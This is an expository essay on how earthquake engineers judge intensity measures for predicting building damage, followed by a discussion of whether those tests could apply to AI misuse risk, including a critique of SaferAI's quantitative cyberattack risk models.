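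The possible errors differed more. Using records half a unit off in magnitude changes the predicted drift by a median of 16 percent. Using records with an epsilon of 0 where 1.5 would be right changes it by 34 percent, and Baker and Cornell note that such a mismatch is not uncommon. Epsilon also predicted collapse better than magnitude did, although the evidence was weak, with a median p-value of 0.14.

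These p-values are not strong evidence by themselves. Epsilon reached 0.05 or below at only seven of the 13 levels, and because the same 40 records were used each time, the 13 results are not independent. The physical explanation is more convincing. A record with a high epsilon is unusually strong at the building's natural period, but usually less exceptional at other periods. Baker and Cornell use an earlier formula for the correlation between spectral accelerations at two periods:

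$$\rho = 1 - 0.33\,\left|\ln\frac{T_1}{T_2}\right|$$

The correlation is 0.54 for periods of 0.8 and 0.2 seconds, so a record two standard deviations above the mean at 0.8 seconds is, on average, about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean at 0.2 seconds. Its spectrum has a peak at the building's period, while a record with a low epsilon tends to have a valley there. When engineers scale both records to the same spectral acceleration, the record with the valley is stronger at the other periods.

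The other periods matter because the building also vibrates in faster modes and its natural period lengthens as damage accumulates. The record with the valley therefore tends to do more damage, even though both records have the same spectral acceleration.

At many sites, the strongest shaking is unusually strong for the earthquake's magnitude and distance, so its epsilon is high. Records chosen without regard to epsilon have an average epsilon close to zero, and they do more damage at the same spectral acceleration. Baker and Cornell found that ignoring epsilon therefore leads to overestimating the building's risk.

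The Van Nuys study could easily have missed this effect. Jalayer and colleagues estimated a coefficient of −0.06 for epsilon, with a p-value of about 0.5 (calculated from their dispersions) and a 95 percent interval of about −0.24 to 0.12. That interval includes Baker and Cornell's median coefficient of −0.20, so the 30 records neither confirm nor rule out an effect of that size.

### Comparing measures in bits

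Jalayer and colleagues compare measures instead of setting a pass mark. They start from a stricter definition, under which a measure is perfectly sufficient if it provides as much information about damage as the entire ground-motion record. They think it unlikely that a single number or a short list of numbers meets this condition. In a computer model without random elements, the record determines the drift exactly, so a perfectly sufficient measure would leave no dispersion in the drift. A measure can therefore be sufficient but inefficient only in the weaker sense of sufficiency, which concerns particular features such as magnitude.

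Since perfection is out of reach, the researchers calculate how far each measure falls short. If an event has probability P, the information missing before it happens is −log₂ P bits. An event with a probability of one half is missing one bit, and an event with a probability of one eighth is missing three. The same idea gives the average information about damage that an engineer gains by learning the whole record x instead of only its intensity:

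$$K_{IM}(x) = \int p(D \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(D \mid x)}{p(D \mid IM(x))}\,dD$$

Here p is a probability density. This quantity, called relative entropy, is zero only if the intensity measure already gave the same prediction as the whole record. Subtracting the value for a second measure from the value for the first removes the density p(D | x) from the logarithm:

$$K_{IM_1}(x) - K_{IM_2}(x) = \int p(D \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(D \mid IM_2(x))}{p(D \mid IM_1(x))}\,dD$$

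In a model without random elements, only the drift D(x) that the record actually causes contributes to the integral. Averaging over all the ground motions that could occur at the site gives the relative sufficiency measure:

$$I(IM_2 \mid IM_1) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log_2 \frac{p(D(x) \mid IM_2(x))}{p(D(x) \mid IM_1(x))}\right]$$

To calculate it, an engineer predicts the drift from each of the two intensity measures, runs the building model and compares the probability density each prediction gave to the drift the model produces. A value of +1 bit means the second measure typically gave that result twice as much density as the first. A negative value means the second measure is less informative than the first.

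GEM Science Tools' *Intensity Measure Selection* describes a program that does this calculation, ranking measures in bits, and also reports efficiency and proficiency. The program follows the method of Ebrahimian and Jalayer (2021), who adopted the relative measure in *Selection of seismic intensity measures for prescribed limit states using alternative nonlinear* because establishing sufficiency itself is "not a trivial task".

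### Why the choice of earthquakes matters

The average in the formula covers every ground motion that could occur at the site. A simple shortcut is to average over the records that engineers used to fit the damage curves. But this gives almost the same ranking as efficiency. If the residuals follow a bell curve, the logarithm of the density for one record is

$$\log_2 p = -\log_2 \beta - \frac{e^2}{2\beta^2 \ln 2} + \text{constant}$$

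where the last term is the same for both measures. Among the fitted records, e² averages about β², because β is the standard deviation of those same residuals. The middle term is therefore also about the same for both measures and cancels, leaving

$$I(IM_2 \mid IM_1) \approx \log_2 \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}$$

For peak ground acceleration compared with spectral acceleration, the formula gives log₂(0.1444/0.3656), or −1.34 bits. Jalayer and colleagues report −1.33. The table shows that their other results for the Van Nuys hotel match the formula just as closely. Its second column is calculated from their dispersions, and all values are in bits relative to spectral acceleration.

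| Intensity measure | From dispersions alone | Average over 30 fitted records | Average over 2,000 simulated motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak ground acceleration | −1.340 | −1.330 | −1.020 |
| Sa\*, the geometric mean of spectral acceleration at the first two periods | −0.337 | −0.338 | +0.542 |
| Two-mode inelastic measure | −1.450 | −1.450 | −1.620 |
| Two-mode elastic measure | +0.114 | +0.115 | +0.560 |
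| Spectral acceleration at both periods, as a pair | +0.115 | +0.140 | +0.330 |
| Peak ground acceleration and magnitude, as a pair | −1.308 | −1.280 | −0.015 |
| Spectral acceleration and epsilon, as a pair | −0.013 | +0.011 | not calculated |

The pairs differ slightly because the dispersion includes a correction for the extra variable. That correction is why epsilon appears to add 0.011 bits even though it raised the dispersion.

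For the last column, Jalayer and colleagues worked out how much earthquakes of each magnitude and distance contribute to the hazard in Van Nuys, then simulated 2,000 ground motions in those proportions. They still used the damage curves from the 30 real records. They left out six motions that caused collapse or a numerical failure.

Sa\* went from worse than spectral acceleration to better, a shift of 0.88 bits. When a curve predicts motions that engineers didn't use to fit it, its average squared error can differ from the dispersion. If Sa\* had predicted the new motions as well as the old ones, the typical error of spectral acceleration would have had to rise from about 0.14 to 0.21 to produce this shift. The small dispersion of spectral acceleration in the 30 records may therefore have made its predictions look more precise than they were for the site.

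Adding magnitude to peak ground acceleration improved the prediction by only 0.05 bits among the fitted records, but by about 1 bit among the simulated motions, which represent the earthquakes that threaten the hotel. With magnitude added, peak ground acceleration was almost as informative as spectral acceleration. Jalayer and colleagues suggest that magnitude added so little among the fitted records because the residuals of those records showed little or no trend with it. Peak ground acceleration would have passed the residual test on the same 30 records, with a p-value of 0.14.

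Which measure is more sufficient therefore depends on the population of earthquakes. Two engineers could study the same building, use the same damage curves and rank the measures differently because their sites have different hazards. Jalayer and colleagues consider the ranking from the simulated motions more defensible. But its accuracy depends on how well the simulations represent real earthquakes, and the results may have changed partly because simulated records differ from real ones.

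The results also depend on the fitted damage curves. Anyone who knows the spectral acceleration at both periods can calculate Sa\*, so the pair must contain at least as much information. Yet the pair gained only 0.330 bits, compared with 0.542 for Sa\*. The regression on 30 records gave the first period about five times as much weight as the second. Sa\* weights them equally, which evidently suited the simulated motions better. A low score can therefore mean that the measure lacks information about damage, or that engineers had too few records to fit its damage curve well.

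## What do the two tests miss?

The most efficient and sufficient intensity measure for predicting a building's drift is the drift itself. It leaves no dispersion, and no other feature of the earthquake can improve the prediction. But to find how often each drift occurs, an engineer would have to run the building model under thousands of ground motions, which is the work an intensity measure should save.

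Lachanas, Vamvatsikos and Dimitrakopoulos (2023), in *Rocking Intensity Measures*, distinguish between using an intensity measure as a proxy for how a structure responds to one particular ground motion and using it to link the hazard curve to the damage curve. They argue that each use needs its own criteria. For the second use, in the risk integral, engineers have added several criteria to efficiency and sufficiency. Rudman, Tubaldi and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of the choice of intensity measure and seismic demand model*, credit Giovenale and co-authors with hazard computability, and Tothong and Luco with robustness to scaling.

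### Hazard computability

Hazard computability is how well one can estimate the yearly frequency of each intensity value. To do this, seismologists need a ground-motion model, an equation that gives the median and scatter of the intensity measure for each magnitude, distance and soil type. Without one, they cannot calculate a hazard curve in the usual way, even if the measure predicts damage well.

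Filtered incremental velocity (FIV3), which describes a few long pulses of acceleration in a record, showed great promise for predicting collapse. But engineers could not fully use it in risk studies because no ground-motion model existed for it, according to *A ground motion prediction equation for filtered incremental velocity, FIV3*. The paper supplied a model for stiff soil, magnitudes 5 to 8 and distances up to 150 kilometres. The model's predictions were considerably less uncertain than those for spectral acceleration, so the lack of a model had been the only obstacle to using FIV3.

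Gerontati and Vamvatsikos (2022) point out in *A comparison of three scalar intensity measures for non-structural component assessment of nuclear power plants* that real studies need several models, because analysts combine competing models to represent their uncertainty. Aristeidou, Shahnazaryan and O'Reilly (2024) were still calling for correlation models for FIV3. Engineers need these models for hazard analysis and for choosing records.

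Average spectral acceleration largely avoids the problem. It is the geometric mean of spectral acceleration at n periods, so its median and scatter follow from existing models:

$$\mu_{avg} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mu_i, \qquad \sigma_{avg}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j \rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j$$

Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of spectral acceleration at period i, and ρ_ij is the correlation between periods i and j. If two periods have equal scatter and a correlation of 0.54, the average has 12 percent less scatter than either period alone.

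More elaborate measures can be harder to use. In *A New Intensity Measure That Accounts for the Effects of Spectral Acceleration*, Marafi, Berman and Eberhard (2017) multiplied spectral acceleration by the duration of the shaking and the shape of its spectrum, each raised to a power. Across 30 concrete frame buildings, this reduced the average dispersion of the intensity at collapse from 0.40 to 0.27, enough to cut the number of runs needed by more than half. They chose the powers to fit the same collapse results, so other buildings may benefit less. Nearly all of the improvement came from spectral shape. But a hazard curve for the combined measure also requires predictions of shape and duration, and the shape term depends on how far the building can bend before it fails.

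### Scaling up weak records

Recordings of very strong shaking are rare, so engineers often multiply weaker records by a constant. A measure is robust to scaling if scaled records cause the same damage, on average, as unscaled records of the same intensity. Engineers can check this by scaling all records to one intensity and regressing the logarithm of damage on the logarithm of the scale factor. A slope of 0.1, for example, would mean that records multiplied by four cause about 15 percent more damage than unscaled ones.

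Spectral acceleration at a single period can fail this check because records that need a large scale factor often have a low epsilon, which makes them too damaging once scaled. Kazantzi and Vamvatsikos (2015), in *Intensity measure selection for vulnerability studies of building classes*, found that single-period measures introduce bias when records are heavily scaled, and that averaging over several periods significantly reduces it.

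Some measures don't scale predictably. Bracketed duration is the time between the first and last moments when acceleration exceeds a fixed threshold, so doubling the accelerations in a record lengthens it by an amount that depends on the record. Marafi and colleagues left it out for this reason and used a definition of duration that scaling doesn't change.

### Measures for a class of buildings

Insurers need damage curves for whole classes of buildings. Spectral acceleration at one building's natural period may suit that building but work poorly for others in its class. Kazantzi and Vamvatsikos studied sets of low-rise and high-rise buildings. They tested measures against the drift and acceleration of individual storeys, which relate more directly to losses than the building's largest storey drift does.

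One recommendation is to average spectral acceleration over several periods, from the building class's average second-mode period to above its average first-mode period. The range extends past the first-mode period because damaged buildings sway more slowly. The resulting measure accounts for differences between buildings and changes within one building during an earthquake.

A simpler measure can be good enough. Gerontati and Vamvatsikos modelled equipment in a nuclear power plant, a very stiff structure with a natural period of 0.26 seconds. Average spectral acceleration was the most efficient measure, with dispersions of about 0.15 to 0.35 depending on the equipment's own period. Peak ground acceleration, the nuclear industry's traditional choice, had dispersions of up to 0.50. They still consider it viable because, for equipment with very short periods, it was nearly as efficient and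 depended least on magnitude.

### Grigoriu's criticism

Grigoriu questions whether spectral acceleration is a reasonable measure. It describes the response of a simple oscillator that never yields, while real buildings vibrate in several modes and yield in strong shaking. He argues that the oscillator's response and the building's depend on each other only weakly, so damage curves based on spectral acceleration are too uncertain to be useful. To isolate this problem, he simulated ground motions with known statistical properties, which removes errors due to scarce or badly scaled records.

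Grigoriu's first example, an oscillator with a one-second period that becomes stiffer as it moves further from rest, favours spectral acceleration. In weak shaking, its largest displacement had a correlation of almost 1 with spectral acceleration. When he made the shaking ten times as strong, the correlation fell to 0.81. It was lower still among the largest responses, which matter most for damage.

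Much of this further decline would occur even if the measure worked equally well at every level, because selecting only large responses narrows their range, which lowers the correlation. The last column of the table shows the decline for two normally distributed quantities with an overall correlation of 0.81 and constant scatter.

| Responses included | Correlation in Grigoriu's simulation | Correlation expected from selection alone |
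|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Largest 9,000 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Largest 1,200 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Largest 600 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Largest 150 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

His second example is a Bouc–Wen system, a common model of a structure that yields and absorbs energy as it sways. He found spectral acceleration and displacement to be nearly independent, with a fitted dependence parameter of about 0.0000015, where zero means complete independence.

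This result is less general than it looks because all 500 simulated motions represent one kind of event, a magnitude 5.0 earthquake 185 kilometres away, so their intensities differ only by chance. A risk study covers shaking from faint to violent, and damage would normally increase over that range. The choice of period may also have contributed to the result. With Grigoriu's parameters, the system is initially 2.8 times as stiff as a one-second oscillator, which gives it a period of about 0.6 seconds for small movements. If he calculated spectral acceleration at one second, as in the first example, he used the wrong period for weak shaking. He shows that lightly damped oscillators with well-separated periods respond almost independently.

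Grigoriu also considers using two numbers. In a linear structure with two modes, the largest response had a correlation of 0.64 with one mode's response and 0.45 with the other's. If all three were normally distributed, knowing the first mode's response would reduce the standard deviation of the structure's response by 23 percent, and knowing both would reduce it by 35 percent. The second number clearly helps, but most of the scatter remains even though the structure never yields.

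Grigoriu concludes that damage curves should instead depend directly on the parameters that determine the statistics of the ground motion. In a companion paper, Grigoriu (2016) writes that efficiency and sufficiency are "rarely if ever satisfied in practice". Vargas-Alzate (2022) found that most of 18 measures were not sufficient, which offers some support for this claim.

### Choosing records that match the site

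An insufficient measure can still give the right risk if engineers choose records whose magnitudes and distances match the site's mix at each intensity. The share of runs that end in damage then estimates the probability of damage at that site. In the invented example used to explain sufficiency, an engineer whose site gets strong shaking only from large earthquakes would use only records of large earthquakes and get the correct collapse probability of 0.4.

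The same argument weakens Grigoriu's objection. If damage were completely independent of intensity, the damage curve would be flat, and the risk integral would multiply the yearly number of earthquakes by the overall probability of damage. The result would still be right if the records represented the site's earthquakes. A weak measure therefore requires more runs, because there is more scatter, but it does not by itself make the estimate wrong.

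Records should match not only magnitude and distance but also epsilon, the number of standard deviations by which the shaking differs from average. Suppose the shaking of interest is 1.5 standard deviations above average at a period of 0.8 seconds. If the correlation between shaking at 0.8 and 0.2 seconds is 0.54, suitable records should average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean at 0.2 seconds, with a scatter of 0.84 standard deviations. Repeating this for other periods gives a target for the whole spectrum.

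In 2013, Lin, Haselton and Baker applied this approach to a model of a 20-storey concrete frame. They tried spectral acceleration at several periods as the intensity measure and found that the yearly rates of drift depended little on the period, provided the records matched the site's hazard. Bradley had argued in 2012 that the choice of measure matters little if engineers select records carefully.

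The disadvantage is that the damage curve then applies to only one site. Seismologists and structural engineers can no longer work separately, because a different mix of earthquakes requires different records. Another option is to add the missing features to the regression, as Vargas-Alzate did to construct what he calls an "ideal" measure.

### How much the choice changes the final risk

Most comparisons of intensity measures examine only scatter and p-values. Rudman and colleagues checked the final risk estimate against a benchmark that didn't use an intensity measure. They simulated 100 sets of 1,000 ground motions at an imaginary site and applied them to a model of a three-storey steel office building. They then weighted the runs by how often such earthquakes occur to get the yearly rate of each level of drift.

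They then estimated the same rates using 15 intensity measures and five ways of drawing the damage curve: a straight line, two joined lines, two machine-learning models, and a method that sorts the records into 50 bins by intensity and counts how often drift exceeds each level. For each combination, they converted the rates into yearly probabilities and recorded the largest gap from the benchmark.

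Spectral acceleration was the most efficient measure, but its best result ranked fourth for accuracy. The most accurate combination was the binned curve with Arias intensity, which adds up the squared acceleration over the whole record. Two measures based on ground displacement and two based on duration did badly no matter how the researchers drew the curve.

They also calculated how well each criterion predicted accuracy when the damage curve was a straight line. The table shows this as R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the criterion explains. Practicality is the slope of the line, and sufficiency is the p-value from the residual test.

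| Criterion | All 15 measures | Without the four worst |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.787 | 0.260 |
| Practicality | 0.729 | 0.003 |
| Sufficiency for magnitude | 0.359 | 0.602 |
| Sufficiency for distance | 0.113 | 0.492 |

Efficiency identified the bad measures but was much less useful for choosing among the good ones, where sufficiency predicted accuracy better. This makes sense because, with 1,000 records per set, a dispersion of 0.4 leaves a standard error of only about 1.3 percent, so bias matters more than scatter. Still, 11 measures are too few to be sure. The 95 percent interval for the correlation with accuracy is about −0.1 to 0.85 for efficiency and 0.3 to 0.9 for magnitude sufficiency.

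The shape of the fitted damage curve mattered at least as much as the choice of intensity measure. A straight line overestimated the risk for every measure because the building responds differently once it yields. Seven measures failed the distance test with a straight line, but all except the two duration measures passed both the magnitude and distance tests with two joined lines. Most of the apparent insufficiency therefore came from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

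The best choice also depended on the number of records. With fewer than 700, spectral acceleration and two joined lines gave the most accurate estimate. With 50, the binned curve for Arias intensity was 20 percent less accurate than the next worst method, because each bin contained a single record.

Errors carried over into the damage estimates. Even with the binned curve, measures based on ground acceleration overestimated every level of damage to a staircase and the two lighter levels of damage to a partition wall. Rudman and colleagues caution that they studied one building and one type of response, so another building could produce a different ranking.

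### Recordings from real buildings

Simulations can only show which measure works best for simulated buildings. Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton used their 479 recorded responses to compare six measures by efficiency, sufficiency and a third criterion from causal inference. Causal inference is a group of methods for estimating how one quantity affects another from data that didn't come from a controlled experiment.

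Magnitude complicates such estimates because it can affect the building both through the intensity measure and in other ways, such as by prolonging the shaking. The researchers gave the recordings unequal weights so that intensity no longer correlated with magnitude, distance or soil type. For the two spectral measures, the weights also removed the correlation with the building's estimated period. They then fitted a line to the weighted data, whose slope is the causal effect, the percentage change in response for a 1 percent change in intensity. They consider the measure with the largest effect the best. The table shows the results of the weighting method that removed the correlations most completely.

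| Intensity measure | Drift: dispersion | Drift: causal effect | Floor acceleration: dispersion | Floor acceleration: causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak ground acceleration | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Peak ground velocity | 1.07 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| Cumulative absolute velocity | 1.12 | 1.69 | 0.66 | 1.54 |
| Arias intensity | 1.13 | 1.39 | 0.67 | 1.36 |
| Spectral acceleration | 1.55 | 1.11 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
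| Average spectral acceleration | 1.41 | 1.11 | 0.63 | 1.01 |

Spectral acceleration was the least efficient of the six measures in these recordings, although in simulations it usually predicts drift more efficiently than peak ground acceleration. The researchers suggest that this is because more than half of the buildings have five storeys or fewer and most barely yielded. They also estimated each building's period from a building-code formula, and errors in those periods would make the spectral measures appear less efficient.

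For floor acceleration, peak ground acceleration was the most efficient measure, as simulations had suggested, but it had the second-smallest causal effect. Cumulative absolute velocity had the largest causal effect on both drift and floor acceleration.

The causal ranking has the same weakness as practicality, because slopes depend on how one expresses the measure. Arias intensity is based on the sum of squared accelerations. Taking its square root would keep the same information but double its causal effect on drift to 2.77, well above that of cumulative absolute velocity. The method is useful for separating the effects of intensity and magnitude, but the size of the slope is a poor basis for choosing between measures.

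### Simulators and archives

Comparing a risk estimate with the true risk requires a simulator. Rudman and colleagues knew the true risk only because they could generate 100,000 ground motions and run the building model under each one. Testing robustness to scaling also requires a model, since nobody can repeat a past earthquake at twice the strength.

Matching records to a site requires a large archive. If epsilon follows a bell curve, only about 7 percent of records have a value above 1.5. An archive of 1,000 records would contain about 67 of them, and fewer would remain after the engineer also matched magnitude and distance. Causal weighting also requires a large archive. In Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton's study, the 479 weighted recordings were equivalent to only 129 to 220 equally weighted ones, depending on the intensity measure.

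Engineers can check hazard computability before they analyze any buildings, by asking whether a model exists that predicts the intensity measure. AI hazards have no simulator comparable to those used for buildings, so hazard computability is the easiest of these criteria to apply first.

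## What data would the tests need for AI?

To run the two tests on AI hazards, a researcher would need a table that lists, for each event, the damage, the value of the candidate intensity measure and any other features that might affect the damage. No such table appears to exist. The closest published work, a set of cyberattack models from the research organisation SaferAI, relies on expert estimates because data on real attacks are sparse.

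### Translating the tests

The data requirements described here are an inference from the tests' engineering definitions. The tests would need a table in which each row records one attempt at misuse or one run of an AI agent, including those that ended harmlessly.

The damage needs a single unit, such as dollars lost. Most attempts probably cause no damage at all, which creates a problem for the dispersion because zero has no logarithm. One solution is to split the prediction in two:

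$$P(D > d \mid IM) = P(D > 0 \mid IM)\; P(D > d \mid D > 0,\, IM)$$

The first factor is the probability that an attempt does any damage. The second describes how large the damage is when there is some, and the dispersion β applies only to this second factor. OpenQuake treats collapsed buildings similarly, and the same weakness applies here. A measure could predict the size of losses well but predict poorly which attempts succeed.

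The relative sufficiency measure doesn't need the split, because it uses only the probability that each intensity measure gave to what happened. Suppose 10 percent of attempts succeed, and an intensity measure sorts them into two equal groups with success rates of 2 and 18 percent. Knowing an attempt's group then gives about 0.06 bits of information about whether it succeeds. A measure that separated successes from failures perfectly would give 0.47 bits per attempt.

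The amount of data needed depends on the scatter. Drift in the Van Nuys hotel had a dispersion (β) of 0.14 when spectral acceleration was the measure, so three runs were enough to estimate the median drift with a standard error of about 10 percent. Losses from cyberattacks could vary far more. If β were 2, about two thirds of losses would fall within a factor of 7.4 of the median, and the same precision would require data from 400 independent successful attacks, or (2/0.1)², at a single value of the measure.

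For the sufficiency test, at least six other features of an event need checking.

| Feature | Why it might still predict damage |
|---|---|
| Developer | Systems with equal scores may differ in skills that the test doesn't cover |
| Harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions | The same model may get further with better tools |
| Access route | An online service can refuse requests or close an account, while a downloaded model runs without supervision |
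| Computing budget | A system that can make many tries may succeed where a single try fails |
| Date | Defenders repair weaknesses and attackers change tactics |
| Target | A large company may have better defences and more to lose |

Some of these features probably matter. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting and the tools connected to them. A score measured with one harness may therefore predict damage poorly when an attacker uses another. The date could matter even if the AI system stays the same, because ransom payments vary widely from year to year.

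### Capability as a source measure

A capability score is more like an earthquake's magnitude than the shaking at a site. This comparison is also an inference, but it builds on a distinction AI risk researchers already make. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls capabilities "sources of risks, not risks themselves" and treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model.

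How hard an earthquake shakes a building depends on distance and soil as well as magnitude. Similarly, how much an AI system helps an attacker depends on access, safeguards and the harness as well as the system's capability score. Suppose two people attempt the same attack with the same model. One uses an online service that refuses to help, and the other runs a copy with the safeguards removed. The capability score is the same for both attempts, but only the second attacker gets any help. A damage function based on the score would average over the two cases, and that average would be wrong wherever the mix of attackers differed from the mix in the data used to fit the function.

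A measure at the site would describe the help that the attacker actually received. One possibility is the share of the attack's steps for which the system supplied working code or instructions. Researchers could try to predict this quantity from the capability score, much as seismologists predict shaking from magnitude:

$$\ln Q = f(C, S, A) + \eta$$

Q is the help received, C the capability score, S the strength of the safeguards, A the access route and harness, and η the remaining scatter. If Q were a sufficient measure, the capability score would be one of the features that stop mattering once Q is known. The score would still be useful, just as magnitude is useful for calculating a hazard curve.

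The analogy is limited because attackers, unlike soil in an earthquake, adapt by looking for ways around safeguards and can switch to another system. Some capability tests also measure conditions closer to the site than others do. If testers use the product as customers receive it, with its safeguards on, the score already reflects part of what happens between the source and the attacker.

### The SaferAI cyber models

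In December 2025, SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the models, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind them.

The researchers started by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which gave around 560 possibilities. They kept scenarios that were realistic, common in the past, different from one another and likely to change with AI. The final nine are:

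- phishing by amateurs
- data theft using bought passwords
- the theft and resale of login details
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic
- ransomware attacks on small companies
- ransomware attacks on large companies
- sabotage of small infrastructure facilities
- sabotage of large infrastructure facilities
- espionage by states

Each model multiplies four risk factors. In simplified notation,

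$$R(B) = N(B)\; A(B)\; P(B)\; L(B)$$

- R is the expected yearly loss in US dollars.
- N is the number of attackers.
- A is the number of attempts each attacker makes per year.
- P is the probability that an attempt succeeds.
- L is the loss from each successful attempt.
- B is the AI system's performance on a benchmark.

The factors multiply, so an AI system that raised each of the four by 20 percent would roughly double the expected loss (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

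The probability of success is itself a product. The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that groups hackers' methods into 14 tactics, and assumed that an attack fails if any step fails:

$$P(B) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Here s_i means success at step i.

SaferAI first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, using threat reports, crime statistics and case studies. An expert reviewed each model. To test whether such reviews catch errors, the researchers changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model and told the reviewer only that some values might be false. His comments supported moving all three back towards their original values.

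The researchers next estimated uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI system. They used two benchmarks as key risk indicators. One was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The other was BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. The AI system has to detect, exploit or repair each one.

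SaferAI chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, it asked experts what value a risk factor would take if attackers had full access to an AI system that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The model for ransomware attacks on small companies has ten quantities to estimate, so each expert had up to 50 of these questions to answer.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed a Delphi procedure, in which experts make estimates on their own, discuss them as a group and then revise them. For each answer, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

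The nine experts covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts and make the estimates. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower.

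A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from a distribution fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplied the values. Many runs together gave a range of possible values for the expected yearly loss.

With the AI systems of late 2025, the expected loss was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' responses for these two scenarios included the possibility that AI tools might mislead or slow down the attackers, and they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

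A benchmark score in the SaferAI models plays a different role from an intensity measure in the risk integral. An intensity measure takes a new value in every event and affects only the damage, while the hazard curve gives the frequency. The benchmark score stays the same for all attacks in a scenario and affects both their number and the damage they do. The models also assume that every attacker has full access to the system's dangerous capabilities, which is like calculating earthquake damage without considering distance from the fault.

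### What the selection rules check

SaferAI used five rules to choose two of 24 cybersecurity benchmarks. Each rule has a practical purpose, and some resemble criteria that engineers use.

| Rule | What it requires | Nearest engineering criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Unsaturated | The best systems score well below the maximum | Practicality, since a score stuck at its ceiling can't rise with damage |
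| Community validated | Researchers widely use and cite the benchmark | None |
| Relevant | The tasks resemble steps in the attack | Physical reasons for a choice, such as matching a building's natural period |
| Statically scored | A fixed method decides whether an answer is correct, without another AI system as judge | Hazard computability, which needs scores that stay comparable over time |
| Rankable by difficulty | A system that solves a hard task can also solve the easier ones | None, although a damage function does need an ordered axis |

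None of the five rules measures scatter, so a benchmark could satisfy them all even if losses varied a hundredfold among attacks that used systems with the same score. Relevance makes efficiency more plausible, but the researchers judged relevance by comparing the tasks with the attack steps, without data on damage.

In some scenarios, even the benchmarks' relevance is doubtful. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark tests social engineering, the skill of deceiving people. Yet amateur phishing, which depends on that skill, had the largest increase in expected loss with the AI systems of late 2025.

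Experts' estimates of uplift rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. Comparing these rises comes closer to the engineering criterion of practicality, which compares slopes, and it has the same problem that Khosravikia and Clayton identified in that criterion. The researchers say that BountyBench may be more relevant, or that its five tasks may just cover a wider range of difficulty.

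The rules don't test conditional independence either. It is built into the models, because each risk factor depends on the AI system only through its benchmark result. Two systems with the same result always get the same risk within a scenario, whoever developed them and whatever harness they use. Real systems don't all solve tasks in the same order, so Murray and colleagues have to approximate when they place one on the scale, and systems at the same point may have different skills.

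The models do treat small and large companies separately, so their estimates can depend on the target. For the same improvement in AI, the estimated number of ransomware attackers rises for small companies but barely changes for large ones. If these estimates are right, a capability score alone is insufficient with respect to the target.

Each risk factor also depends on only one benchmark. A sufficiency test would check whether a second benchmark improves the prediction, but doing this by expert judgement would take more work. With five levels on each benchmark, experts would have to consider 25 combinations for every factor instead of five levels.

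### Why expert disagreement is not dispersion

The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, than about probabilities. Their estimates of uplift in these quantities also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The researchers think this partly reflects real uncertainty about what the ability to solve advanced tasks implies for attacks. They found no such trend for probabilities, but probabilities can't exceed 1, which may have limited how much the estimates could vary.

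The experts' estimates vary because people have different beliefs about an average, whereas dispersion is variation between events. The spread of the estimates therefore doesn't show that capability scores become less efficient at higher levels. Murray and colleagues state in their methodology paper that the randomness in their simulation represents uncertainty about parameters, "not run-to-run outcome variability". They likewise asked the simulated experts for the average success rate across many different attempts, with a range that excludes variation within the population.

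Disagreement among experts does not measure the dispersion of losses. Nine experts could all agree that 10 percent of attempts succeed and that a success costs $1 million on average, but nine out of ten attempts would still cause no loss, and the rest might cost anything from thousands to many millions of dollars. Conversely, if every successful attack cost the same but nobody knew how much, experts might disagree widely about a cost that has no dispersion.

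The two kinds of spread add up in a simple way. Suppose expert j believes that log damage follows a bell curve with mean m_j and standard deviation β_j. Picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome gives a total variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln D) = \overline{\beta_j^{\,2}} + \operatorname{Var}(m_j)$$

The first term is the average of the experts' estimates of scatter, and the second is their disagreement about the mean. If every expert correctly put β at 0.5 but their means had a standard deviation of 1, the total standard deviation would be 1.12. Anyone who mistook this total for β would overestimate the number of incidents needed by a factor of five. New evidence can reduce the experts' disagreement, but not the variation between attacks with the same score.

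SaferAI could ask experts about scatter directly, for example how much more the costliest tenth of attacks would cost than a typical one. The methodology paper mentions a possible extension, a two-level simulation that separates uncertainty about the parameters from variation in outcomes. The experts' answers would still be opinions, and researchers would need data on outcomes to check them.

### Sources of data

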